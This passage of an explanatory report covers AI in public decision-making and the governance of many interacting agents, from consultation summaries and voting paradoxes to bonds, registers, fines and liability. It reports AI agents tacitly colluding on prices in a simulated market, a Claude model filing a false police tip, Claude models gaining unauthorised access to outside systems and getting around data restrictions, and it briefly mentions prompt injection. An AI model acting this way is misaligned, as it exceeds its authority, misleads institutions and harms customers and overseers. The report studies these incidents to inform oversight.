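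That is encouraging for common opinions, but it doesn't show that the tool would find a rare fact. A summary could correctly report that most residents of a river city worry about flooding and still leave out a single report of a blocked drain. A better test would be to plant a few unusual but important facts among the responses and count how many appear in the summary.

AI summaries can also affect decisions about individuals. In a pilot that the British Home Office reported in 2025, a language model summarised asylum interviews for the officials deciding the claims. It saved them about 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. An official who must reread the whole transcript to find such errors loses most of the time saved.

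People can also attack these systems through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the AI in the text they submit. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulates such attacks with data from a British deliberation experiment to examine how their success depends on the balance of opinions and the style of the injected text. A council that uses AI to summarise consultation responses would face the same risk.

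Some governments want to use AI to write rules as well. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Mistakes in a draft are hard to count because there is no single correct text to compare it with. If several departments use the same model, their rules could have the same gaps.

The best-known evidence of bias concerns COMPAS, an older statistical tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend over the next two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Its developer replied that people with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

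Both statements can be true. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of those rated high risk who reoffend, and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk. The share of non-reoffenders who wrongly get a high-risk rating is then

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *s*

If two groups have the same *v* and *s* but different *p*, the share of wrong ratings must also differ, unless the tool makes no mistakes. The numbers in this example are invented.

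| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defendants who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Defendants rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk defendants who reoffend | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| High-risk defendants who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of all non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk | 40% | 17% |

Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. When many courts buy the same tool, its supplier may make that choice for all of them. Human judges face the same conflict and have their own biases, but their mistakes vary more between courtrooms.

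### AI as a mediator and fact-checker

AI can also help citizens make decisions together. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the winning statement. The members then criticise it, and the system revises it.

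The study had 5,734 participants in Britain. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' opinions often moved closer together. The revised statements included minority objections as well as the majority's view. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

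The 56% preference for the machine over human mediators is a modest advantage, and those mediators were other participants, not professionals. The machine also did not check facts, keep discussions on topic or moderate them. Members never talked directly to one another, so they could not ask each other why a policy worried them. It is also easier to agree on a paragraph than on a budget. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can find wording people will accept, but weaker evidence that it can settle a real dispute.

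*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should support deliberation and leave decisions to people, but says existing studies show only that parts of such a system can work in carefully designed settings. A city could test the whole process by randomly assigning either an AI mediator or a human professional to neighbourhood meetings, then checking a year later whether residents still supported what they had agreed.

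Persuasion with facts can also correct false beliefs. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. *Just the Facts* (2026) finds that the effect doesn't depend on trust in AI. Even among people with low trust in it, belief fell by 10.7 points more than in a control group. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the benefit depends on who instructs the model.

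Since 2025, the social network X has let AI programs write Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if human raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. This safeguard limits the harm one biased model can do, provided that the raters are people. A swarm of AI accounts could try to imitate raters from both sides, so X would need a way to tell which accounts belong to real people.

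## How societal goals could be set for AI systems

Someone has to set societal goals before anyone can hold a group of agents to them, and people often disagree about what those goals should be. Nearly everyone wants a hospital's agents to catch sepsis, but such broad agreement is rare on public questions.

### Four meanings of alignment

Suppose someone asks an AI model for a business plan for a tobacco company. A model that only serves its user writes the most profitable plan. A model that also obeys the law leaves out illegal steps, such as advertising to children where the law forbids it. But laws differ between countries, and they may not cover harms that many agents cause together, such as when sellers' agents keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

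The model could instead follow its developer's rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes the tobacco plan as an example. Under the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, the model should write the plan without asking the user to justify the business. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's take priority over those of developers who build on the model, and developers' take priority over users'. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules, which include bans on helping to cause catastrophes or break laws. Most other rules are defaults that users or developers can change.

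Finally, the model could follow a collective choice. Voters who wanted fewer smokers might decide that AI shouldn't help anyone sell cigarettes, even though selling them is legal. Helping with one business plan makes little difference to public health, but a system that improved every brand's marketing could have a large effect.

OpenAI doesn't want its models to work out for themselves what would benefit humanity and then pursue it, because that would require the company to settle moral questions for everyone. Anthropic's document guiding the behaviour of its model, Claude, leaves more to the model's judgement. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) quotes a passage telling Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, although a company wrote that instruction too.

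### A vote without a winner

Putting the question to a vote may not settle it. Imagine three equally large groups choosing what AI models should do with the tobacco request:

- **A:** write the plan
- **B:** write the plan and add facts about the harm smoking does
- **C:** refuse

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** values users' freedom | A | B | C |
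| **Group 2** wants people to know the risks | B | C | A |
| **Group 3** opposes helping, and thinks warnings only make the help look responsible | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by two to one. If a committee votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome.

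Training a model on people's preferences doesn't avoid the problem. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, explain that developers usually turn people's choices between pairs of responses into a single score for each response. Here the scores would have to satisfy

*s*(A) > *s*(B) > *s*(C) > *s*(A)

which is impossible. If all the groups compare each pair equally often, the standard statistical method gives the three responses equal scores. Something other than the public's preferences then decides what the model does.

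### Arrow's theorem

Other methods have the same difficulty as majority voting. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all the conditions in the first column.

| Condition | One way to relax it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The method works whatever rankings people have | Assume that views run along one line, such as from permissive to strict | It can fail when they don't |
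| The group ranks all the options, without cycles | Rank one option above another only when everyone agrees | Most disputes stay unsettled |
| If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | Fix some rankings in advance | The group may get something nobody wants |
| The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | Give points for each place in a voter's ranking | An option with no chance of winning can change the winner |
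| No voter's ranking always prevails | Let one voter decide | Everyone else loses their say |

The first compromise works well for some questions. If group 3 disliked warnings less than unrestricted help, its ranking would be C, B, A. Everyone's views would then fit on a line from permissive to strict, and B would beat both A and C. But many disputes about AI involve several values, such as privacy, safety and cost, and may not fit on one line.

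Scoring ranked options with points always produces a result, though sometimes a tie. Suppose three of five voters rank the options A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two. Whoever draws up the list of possible principles can therefore affect the result without voting.

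Voters could also rate how strongly they feel about each option, which the rankings in Arrow's theorem leave out. But people can exaggerate, and nobody can check that one person's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's.

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) discusses three ways for a model to handle questions that don't need a single answer. The model can present a range of reasonable views, let users steer it towards their own values, or give answers in proportion to opinion in some population. Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable, how far users may steer the model and which population counts. These methods are also little help when everyone must live with one decision, such as which side of a river gets the only flood wall a city can afford.

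### Which decisions people could make together

A vote on a model's values would cover only a small part of its development. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify decisions that affected people could help make, from the first proposal to daily use. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine conflicting preferences.

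| Decision | Who could take part | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow a system for a particular use, and what standards it must meet | Everyone it could affect | Elect a short list of measures, then take the median of the proposed limits |
| What data to train it on | People whose data it would use, and the wider public | Combine people's preferred mixes of data types |
| Which design to use | The public or expert groups acting for it, on matters such as energy use | Vote among designs that can do the job, or let groups veto some |
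| Which values to train into it | Everyone it could affect | Elect a set of principles, much as voters elect a committee |
| Which sources it consults in use | Everyone it could affect | Agree on rules beforehand, since nobody can vote on every answer |

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five groups propose maximum error rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20% for a system that screens job applications. The median is 3%. If the last group proposes 100% instead, the median stays at 3%, but the average rises from 6.2% to 22.2%.

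Bachmann and colleagues also propose tests of whether a finished system responds to what people want. One test is whether taking part ever leaves a group worse off. An auditor could run the system with and without each group's input and count how often the group would have preferred the result without it. Testing only for equal treatment isn't enough, because a system that ignored everyone would pass.

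Their framework doesn't settle who counts as affected or how much weight each group should have, and they haven't tested it on a real system. They want the public to help decide the weights, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. Otherwise, a company could consult widely and still determine the result by choosing whom to count.

### What happened when companies asked

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) began holding "alignment assemblies" in 2023 to find out how the public could influence AI development. CIP and Anthropic then asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen as a representative sample, to help write a constitution for a model. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on one another's. The organisers combined the results into a set of principles, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how they trained a model to follow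 them.

The public's principles overlapped by about 50% with Anthropic's own and emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. But this was an experiment, and Anthropic was using its own constitution for the Claude model it sold. Abiri complains that the company's 79-page constitution of January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment.

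OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) led to changes in the company's official document, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of a series of sensitive requests. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted, postponed or rejected each one after an internal review.

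Participants were not asked to read the Model Spec, so the 80% agreement doesn't mean that they approved of it. The model that applied it had also been trained on human preferences, which may have raised the agreement. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. Changing the document didn't immediately change the models, since training can lag behind it.

OpenAI later published the criteria that the same participants had used to judge responses. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains a full set of about 15,000 criteria and a short set with at most four compatible criteria per request. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the model to include the Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked. The short set includes neither criterion, and Hitzig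 and colleagues acknowledge that it often favours the dominant views among participants. They released both sets for research, so neither binds OpenAI.

Later projects reached more people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found wide variation in what they wanted from models. The dataset is public, but developers don't have to use it. Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users, who came from 159 countries according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Because the participants were all users who volunteered, their answers can't show what the public as a whole wants.

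New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly of 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, who spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI and approved 35 recommendations. A county can act on such advice when it buys or uses software, though it has no say over how a developer trains a model.

### Samples and the final say

A sample of 1,000 people can be enough, though critics often object that these samples are too small. If researchers choose people at random, an estimate near 50% will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the truth, whether the population is a city or the world. A bigger problem is who gets into the sample. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. That left an average of about 37 people for each of the other 18 countries. Even a random sample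 of that size would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

People may also have little time to think. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses instructions that 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary model. The instructions averaged 40 words, and the typical participant finished the whole survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. Assemblies give people more time but cost much more per person, though AI mediators might reduce the cost.

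Abiri raises a more basic objection, which a better sample wouldn't resolve. A company can publish its rules and explain them carefully without giving the people affected any authority over them. It can also limit where the rules apply. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers its general-access models, and the company has specialised models that don't fully fit it. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri points out that Anthropic based this refusal on a contract, not on the constitution, and argues that legislatures and the public should decide such questions.

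Companies can reply that a public document at least lets outsiders tell a mistake from an intended behaviour and criticise either. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also finds written principles much easier for the public to debate than thousands of ratings by paid workers. OpenAI's further reason for keeping its internal review is that participants ranked responses to individual requests, so they may not have considered whether a permissive rule would let somebody manipulate millions of people. This is a good reason to have someone examine effects at scale, but a public regulator could do that too.

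Abiri proposes that the public help draft the principles and that public bodies interpret them. That would give the principles more authority within one country, but companies sell the same models worldwide. Models have been found to disproportionately reflect Western values, so *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) offers training data based on surveys in 92 countries. Averaging across countries could produce a model that suits none of them. Separate versions for each country would avoid this, but a government could then use its country's version to suppress dissent.

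*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) instead proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments. Its main concern is how fast AI should advance. It compares the AI race to a hunt in which catching a stag requires everyone to cooperate, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter would rather share the stag, and leaves only if they doubt that the others will stay. On this view, companies and countries would slow down together if inspectors could verify that everyone was doing so and all sides trusted the body overseeing the slowdown.

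The comparison holds only if every major country prefers a shared slowdown to being ahead. A government that wanted the lead for military reasons would keep racing however much it trusted the assembly. The assembly could still show that governments were acting against the wishes of a representative group of people, including their own citizens.

### Does the economy choose first?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that public consultations about a model's values come too late, because competition already rewards companies for profit and speed, whatever the public says about safety or the environment. It also argues that AI built within an economy that pursues endless growth will pursue growth too.

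O'Neill and colleagues are concerned about the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more production instead of savings. If AI halved the energy needed to make each product but tripled the number made, total energy use would rise by 50%. They therefore want limits on total resource use. They would also replace optimisation with satisficing, which means stopping at a result that is good enough. A purchasing agent, for instance, could accept any supplier that met set price and safety standards, without pressing for ever lower costs. They favour managing AI as a shared resource and prioritising human-controlled tools over autonomous agents.

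AI companies face commercial pressure. Abiri notes that OpenAI announced personalised advertising in January 2026, after its chief executive had called advertising a last resort. In its Model Spec, OpenAI commits not to optimise responses for revenue, but it wrote that commitment itself and can change it.

The claim that AI will itself pursue growth is harder to defend. Developers reward models for preferred or correct answers, not for raising national income, and a model that serves a growing company need not value growth. Governments have also banned profitable products and limited pollution without abandoning growth. People would still need to make collective choices in a different economy, since they disagree about how much growth they want and what they would give up for it. The argument is most convincing as a warning that companies will resist public goals that cost them money.

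### Why one model's goals are not enough

Even if the public agreed on a goal and one developer trained a model to follow it perfectly, other developers' agents wouldn't necessarily follow it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models behave differently when principles conflict. If nine developers' models refuse to write tobacco marketing and the tenth's agrees, tobacco companies will use the tenth. Customers can also modify models whose weights are public. Developers could each consult the public fairly and still get different answers because they asked different people or offered different options.

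Giving every model the same goal would not be enough either, because many societal goals concern a total that no single agent controls. Suppose the goal is for a region to catch no more than 1,000 tonnes of fish a year, and each fishing company's agent obeys a limit of 100 tonnes. Ten companies would meet the goal. If five more arrive, the catch can reach 1,500 tonnes even if every agent keeps to its limit. Somebody has to add up the catches, reduce each agent's share when new companies arrive, and be able to enforce the new limits.

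## Rules and institutions for populations of agents

Holding a group of agents to a shared limit requires someone who can see what the agents are doing together and stop them. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that whether anyone can do this depends on who controls the agents. An insurer with its own team of claims agents can inspect and change every one. When those agents deal with repair shops' agents on a shared platform, the insurer depends on rules that the platform's members have accepted. On the open internet, the insurer may not know who runs the agents it meets, and no authority governs them all.

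Clear roles can fix many problems in an owner's own team, but shared platforms and the open internet need other arrangements.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues expect any single safeguard to fail sometimes, so they propose four layers: the design of the market, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation.

Market design would make harmful behaviour expensive. An agent would deposit a bond before taking on risky work, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or carelessly. The money would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. Agents would also pay for the nuisance they cause. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for adding text to a shared database if 95% of the text repeated what was already there, because clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for others. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading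 if transactions between agents suddenly multiplied.

Each agent would also have to meet minimum safety standards before entering the market. It would need a certificate showing that it resists hostile instructions, and would have to renew it as tests improved. Authorised people would have to be able to stop the agent and any work it had delegated. Otherwise, if an agent had delegated purchases to three others, all three could keep buying after it was switched off.

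Trained human overseers would monitor the market using software and have the authority to intervene. Testers would attack whole groups of agents as well as single ones. After a failure, investigators would use activity logs to work out which agent had caused it. Existing tools are poor at this, as the tests on failed agent teams showed.

Regulation would come from outside the market. Courts would decide who pays for damage, and governments would prevent any owner or group of agents from accumulating too much computing power. Insurers would charge more for riskier roles and could refuse to cover agents without adequate safeguards, which would keep those agents out of markets where insurance is compulsory.

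If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, owners who skip them may win the business, which could undermine the whole arrangement. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay extra for certified agents, but admit that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance. They also warn that agents could send people more requests for approval than they can read.

The four layers would work well together only if their failures were largely uncorrelated. Suppose each layer misses 10% of dangerous events. If the misses are independent, one dangerous event in 10,000 gets past all four layers. But if a shared weakness makes all four fail together on 2% of dangerous events, at least 200 times as many get through.

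The proposal has at least two possible weaknesses of this kind. It relies on AI to judge whether agents have fulfilled contracts, to decide who loses a bond and to help with monitoring and testing. If the same model did all these jobs, one blind spot could affect several layers. It also relies on a central register of agents and their owners. Someone who could forge an entry would escape a bad reputation, a lost bond and a lawsuit all at once.

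### Seven principles and a journal for agents

Törnberg derives seven principles from research on how human institutions sustain cooperation and correct mistakes. He shows how each could apply to science done by AI agents.

| Principle | Application to science | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Those who benefit also contribute | Operators review papers to earn the right to submit their own | Operators farm credits with superficial reviews |
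| Authority is accountable | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal | Established editors accumulate power, and appeals repeat their biases |
| Different jobs stay separate | Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound, and others judge its importance | The two groups may coordinate badly |
| Judgements are independent | Reviewers come from different operators and model families | Different models still share errors |
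| Errors get corrected | The journal rewards replications and flags later papers that relied on a faulty one | Agents start pointless disputes |
| People set the direction | People choose the goals, and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue measurable progress and neglect unexpected discoveries |
| Rules change with experience | Researchers compare rules in experiments and revise them | Agents find ways around the new rules |

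Törnberg has applied the first five principles in MoltJournal, an experimental, not-for-profit journal to which research agents submit papers through a programming interface. Its rules are in a public file that software can read, and a public log records activities and decisions. The journal holds the agents' operators accountable and records which model produced each contribution.

The credit system is meant to prevent papers from piling up faster than anyone can review them. If every paper needed three reviews and submitting one required three credits, an operator who wanted to submit 100 papers would first have to provide 300 adequate reviews. Because the operator earns and spends the credits, replacing an agent with a new copy would not avoid the requirement.

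Two operators could approve each other's papers without reading them. Törnberg suggests having others review the reviews, which would catch some of these approvals but require more reviewing. Requiring many credits to publish would also make it harder for newcomers. He warns that any system for rating reviewers can encourage conformity, since a reviewer who often disagrees with the majority may look unreliable.

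MoltJournal shows that someone can build such an institution, but Törnberg reports no results on whether it produces better science. He proposes giving identical groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, then measuring separately how much they discover and whether they stay within their limits. Such experiments could show whether agents pursue the goals people gave them, but not whether those goals were right.

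### Fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in a companion to the paper on norms and rules, also titled *Institutional AI*. Two AI agents each managed a company and decided how much of two products to make, and each company could make one product more cheaply than its rival. The agents could collude without exchanging messages if each concentrated on the product it made more cheaply and left the other to its rival.

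The experiment copied an earlier study, whose published figures show why companies might be tempted to divide a market. The price of each product was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* was the companies' combined output of that product. Each company could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If both companies competed in both products, the price would settle at about 63 and each company would earn about 1,444 per round. If they divided the market so that each sold only its lower-cost product, each could charge 70 and earn 1,800.

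Let *p* be the probability of getting caught, *S* the expected penalty and Δπ the extra profit from colluding. Collusion stops paying when

*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is about 356. A fine of 35% of the colluding company's profit would be 630, so the authority would have to catch collusion at least 56% of the time. A fine of 100% would require a detection rate of about 20%.

The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs for each. In one, the agents had no rules against collusion. In another, their instructions banned it. In the third, a program watched the companies' output for signs of collusion and applied a "governance graph", a public list of the states a company can be in and what moves it between them. A company that showed signs of collusion went from good standing to a warning, then to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally to suspension. It could return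 to good standing by changing its behaviour.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, but the threat of punishment alone was rarely enough. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, and it issued 427 fines and 303 warnings.

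The size of the improvement is uncertain because the program punished companies partly for the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion. Agents could have learned to avoid those patterns while keeping prices high. Profits fell, but fines also reduce profits, so the prices customers paid would be a better test.

The result supports backing bans with penalties, but enforcement would be harder in a real market. An authority would rarely know every seller's costs and output, which it needs to work out what competition would look like. The simulation had only two companies, and their agents could not talk to each other. A suspended company also could not return under a new name, whereas the owner of a banned agent might do so in a real market.

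### Identity, model records and liability

Fines and bans work only if someone can connect an agent to its owner. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent a cryptographic identity in a register that also lists its verified legal owner. The agent would sign its messages with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature against a public key in the register. Agents created by other agents would also need registered owners.

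A valid signature shows which key signed a message but doesn't prove that the key's owner approved it, because a thief could have used the key or an agent could have exceeded its instructions. The recipient would also need to know what the agent has permission to do and, if the agent is relaying a request, who made it. The A2A protocol doesn't yet carry information about who made a relayed request.

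Agents with different owners may run on the same model, so their decisions may be less independent than they look. If six lenders' agents all reject an applicant, a record of the model and version behind each decision could show that all six came from one model. When a developer finds a fault in a model, the same records would help it trace the decisions the fault may have affected.

Once an investigator knows the owner, a court still has to decide who pays. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which often makes a company liable for harm without dividing the blame among its employees. This works well for a team of agents with one owner, but a group of agents that 50 owners have sent to the same market lacks a company's assets and directors. *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an interview with the philosopher Christian List, raises the same difficulty, because laws deal with individuals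 and organisations and a swarm may be neither.

Harm may occur even when nobody was careless. In the fishing example, every agent kept to its own limit but the region's total catch was too high, so a court looking for fault would find none. An insurance pool funded by all the companies could compensate people who depend on the fish, but it would not restore the stock.

Some agents may have no operator who can stop them. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) describes agents that run on blockchains and other decentralised networks, hold their own cryptographic keys and manage digital money without any one person's permission. A court could order the person who launched such an agent to pay for damage it causes, but that person might be unable to switch it off. Platforms could still refuse to deal with unregistered agents. They could also require a bond, since these agents have money to lose.

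### Limits on speed and numbers

Another approach is to limit how much agents can do before people can react. Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that large swarms should be illegal because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. A ban would be simple to explain, but a company could evade it by dividing a swarm among several subsidiaries. It would also have prevented the 10,000-agent project on the Navier–Stokes equations. The number of agents is also a poor measure of danger, since nine agents with access to a bank's payment system could do more harm than 10,000 working on a proof.

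Tomašev and colleagues suggest a very small tax on each interaction between agents. If the tax were a penny, a person's agent could contact 50 plumbers for 50p, while an attacker who probed a platform ten million times would pay £100,000. The tax would discourage mass activity without anyone having to judge its purpose. However, it would do little to deter a rich campaign from sending an agency 50,000 objections, which would cost £500.

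Circuit breakers, like the brief trading pause in the 2010 flash crash, are better suited to sudden failures. An agent market could begin with rate limits on the fastest agents and pause non-essential activity only if those limits failed. Its operators would have to decide in advance what counts as essential, because stopping a hospital's order for blood could do more harm than the event that triggered the pause.

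### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in their records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

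This was an easy case, with one model, one developer and no lasting damage, but many plausible reporting rules would have missed it. A rule covering only serious harm would not have applied because the spam filter worked, and a rule covering only products in public use would not have applied because Anthropic was running the model internally. Reporting duties therefore need to cover near misses, tests and internal use.

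If the reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, a company can avoid reporting by never checking its records. Companies would therefore need a duty to search as well as to report. Even a large search can miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan found three cases but missed one from January 2026, which Anthropic identified in August after finding transcripts that the scan had left out. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

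The company should also have to tell whoever received the agent's message, because a regulator can't remove a false tip from a police file. If agents had to identify themselves when submitting forms, the police could have seen that the tip came from an agent without waiting for Anthropic to tell them.

Public reports can't always contain enough detail for others to learn from. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident, including models submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on data. It leaves out the affected organisations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable in a public document, but someone should receive the full details in confidence.

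A central collection of reports would be essential for detecting harm that involves many agents. Suppose 40 companies each have an agent that sends the same police force two false tips in a month. The police would have 80 false leads, but each company would see only two minor mistakes. Only the police, or someone with all the reports, could see the whole problem.

### Harm without an author

Baronchelli uses an idea from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes to explain why harm from many agents is difficult to assign to anyone. Hobbes wrote that when a representative makes an agreement with someone's authority, the agreement binds the person who gave that authority. In this sense, the author of an AI agent's purchases is the principal who authorised them. But when thousands of agents bargain with one another, they may settle on usual prices and standard terms, which nobody authorised.

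Baronchelli therefore proposes testing any system of rules by asking whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to put it right. The test gives mixed results when applied to several harms that agents could cause.

| Harm | Whom the injured person could reach | What might remain uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| A model sends the police a false tip | The developer that ran the model | Little, once the police know who sent it |
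| Sellers' agents keep prices high without an agreement | Each seller, which may have broken no law | The high prices |
| Twenty employers' models reject the same applicant | Each employer, about its own decision | The applicant's exclusion from all 20 jobs |
| Purchasing agents make a harsh contract clause standard | The other party to the contract | The clause's use across the industry |

Existing laws mostly place duties on identifiable companies. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the developers and users of particular AI systems. Europe's rules for trading algorithms likewise apply to each investment firm separately, so they do little to prevent herding.

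The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and makes companies jointly liable when several are responsible for the same damage. An injured person could claim the full amount from any one of them. But the person has to show that a product was defective, and the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not high prices or missed jobs.

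US competition law probably doesn't cover tacit collusion. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic's disclosures prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. The directive could prevent more false tips, but it addresses each company's agents rather than interactions between several companies' agents.

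The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is already responsible for finding and reducing risks to Britain's financial system as a whole, such as herding. It could respond to a dangerous pattern without proving that any one firm had done wrong. However, it doesn't handle individual complaints, so it would not satisfy Baronchelli's test for a saver who had lost money. Britain has no comparable body that monitors the combined effect of hiring models or contract terms.

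Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk they examine and describe the gaps where nobody can. They leave governments to decide whether to fill those gaps.

### Too much control or too little

A single authority with power over all agents could combine reports from every company, lower everyone's limits and settle disputes. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a sufficiently capable group of agents, could take it over and disable its safeguards or use them as weapons. If people needed agents to buy goods, apply for jobs and write to officials, a government that could cancel any agent's registration could shut a critic out of much of ordinary life.

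Baronchelli thinks it is more likely that a few large platforms would each govern their own agents strictly, and nobody would be able to settle disputes between platforms. Suppose a traveller's agent on one platform books a room through a hotel's agent on another, and the hotel has no record of the booking. Each platform's log supports its own customer. The traveller can complain to both platforms, but neither can order the other to pay.

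Platforms and agents' owners already disagree about who decides where an agent may go. Amazon argues that it can keep the AI company Perplexity's agent off its site even if a customer has sent it. Perplexity argues that an agent with a customer's permission acts as an extension of that customer. If Amazon is right, a large platform could protect itself from badly behaved agents, but it could also shut out agents that help customers find lower prices elsewhere.

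Baronchelli would divide authority among several institutions, as in markets, where a stock exchange can pause trading, a regulator can fine a firm and a court can award damages. For agents, one body could run the register of owners but have no say over what agents do. Platforms could suspend agents, and an independent tribunal could hear appeals and settle disputes between platforms.

Dividing power makes abuse harder but also slows decisions, and a crash among agents could be over before a tribunal met. Platforms could therefore have emergency powers that take effect immediately but expire quickly. For example, a platform might suspend an agent for an hour on its own authority but need the tribunal's approval to exclude it for a month. The agent's owner would get a hearing before any long exclusion, although an hour's suspension at the wrong moment could still do serious harm.
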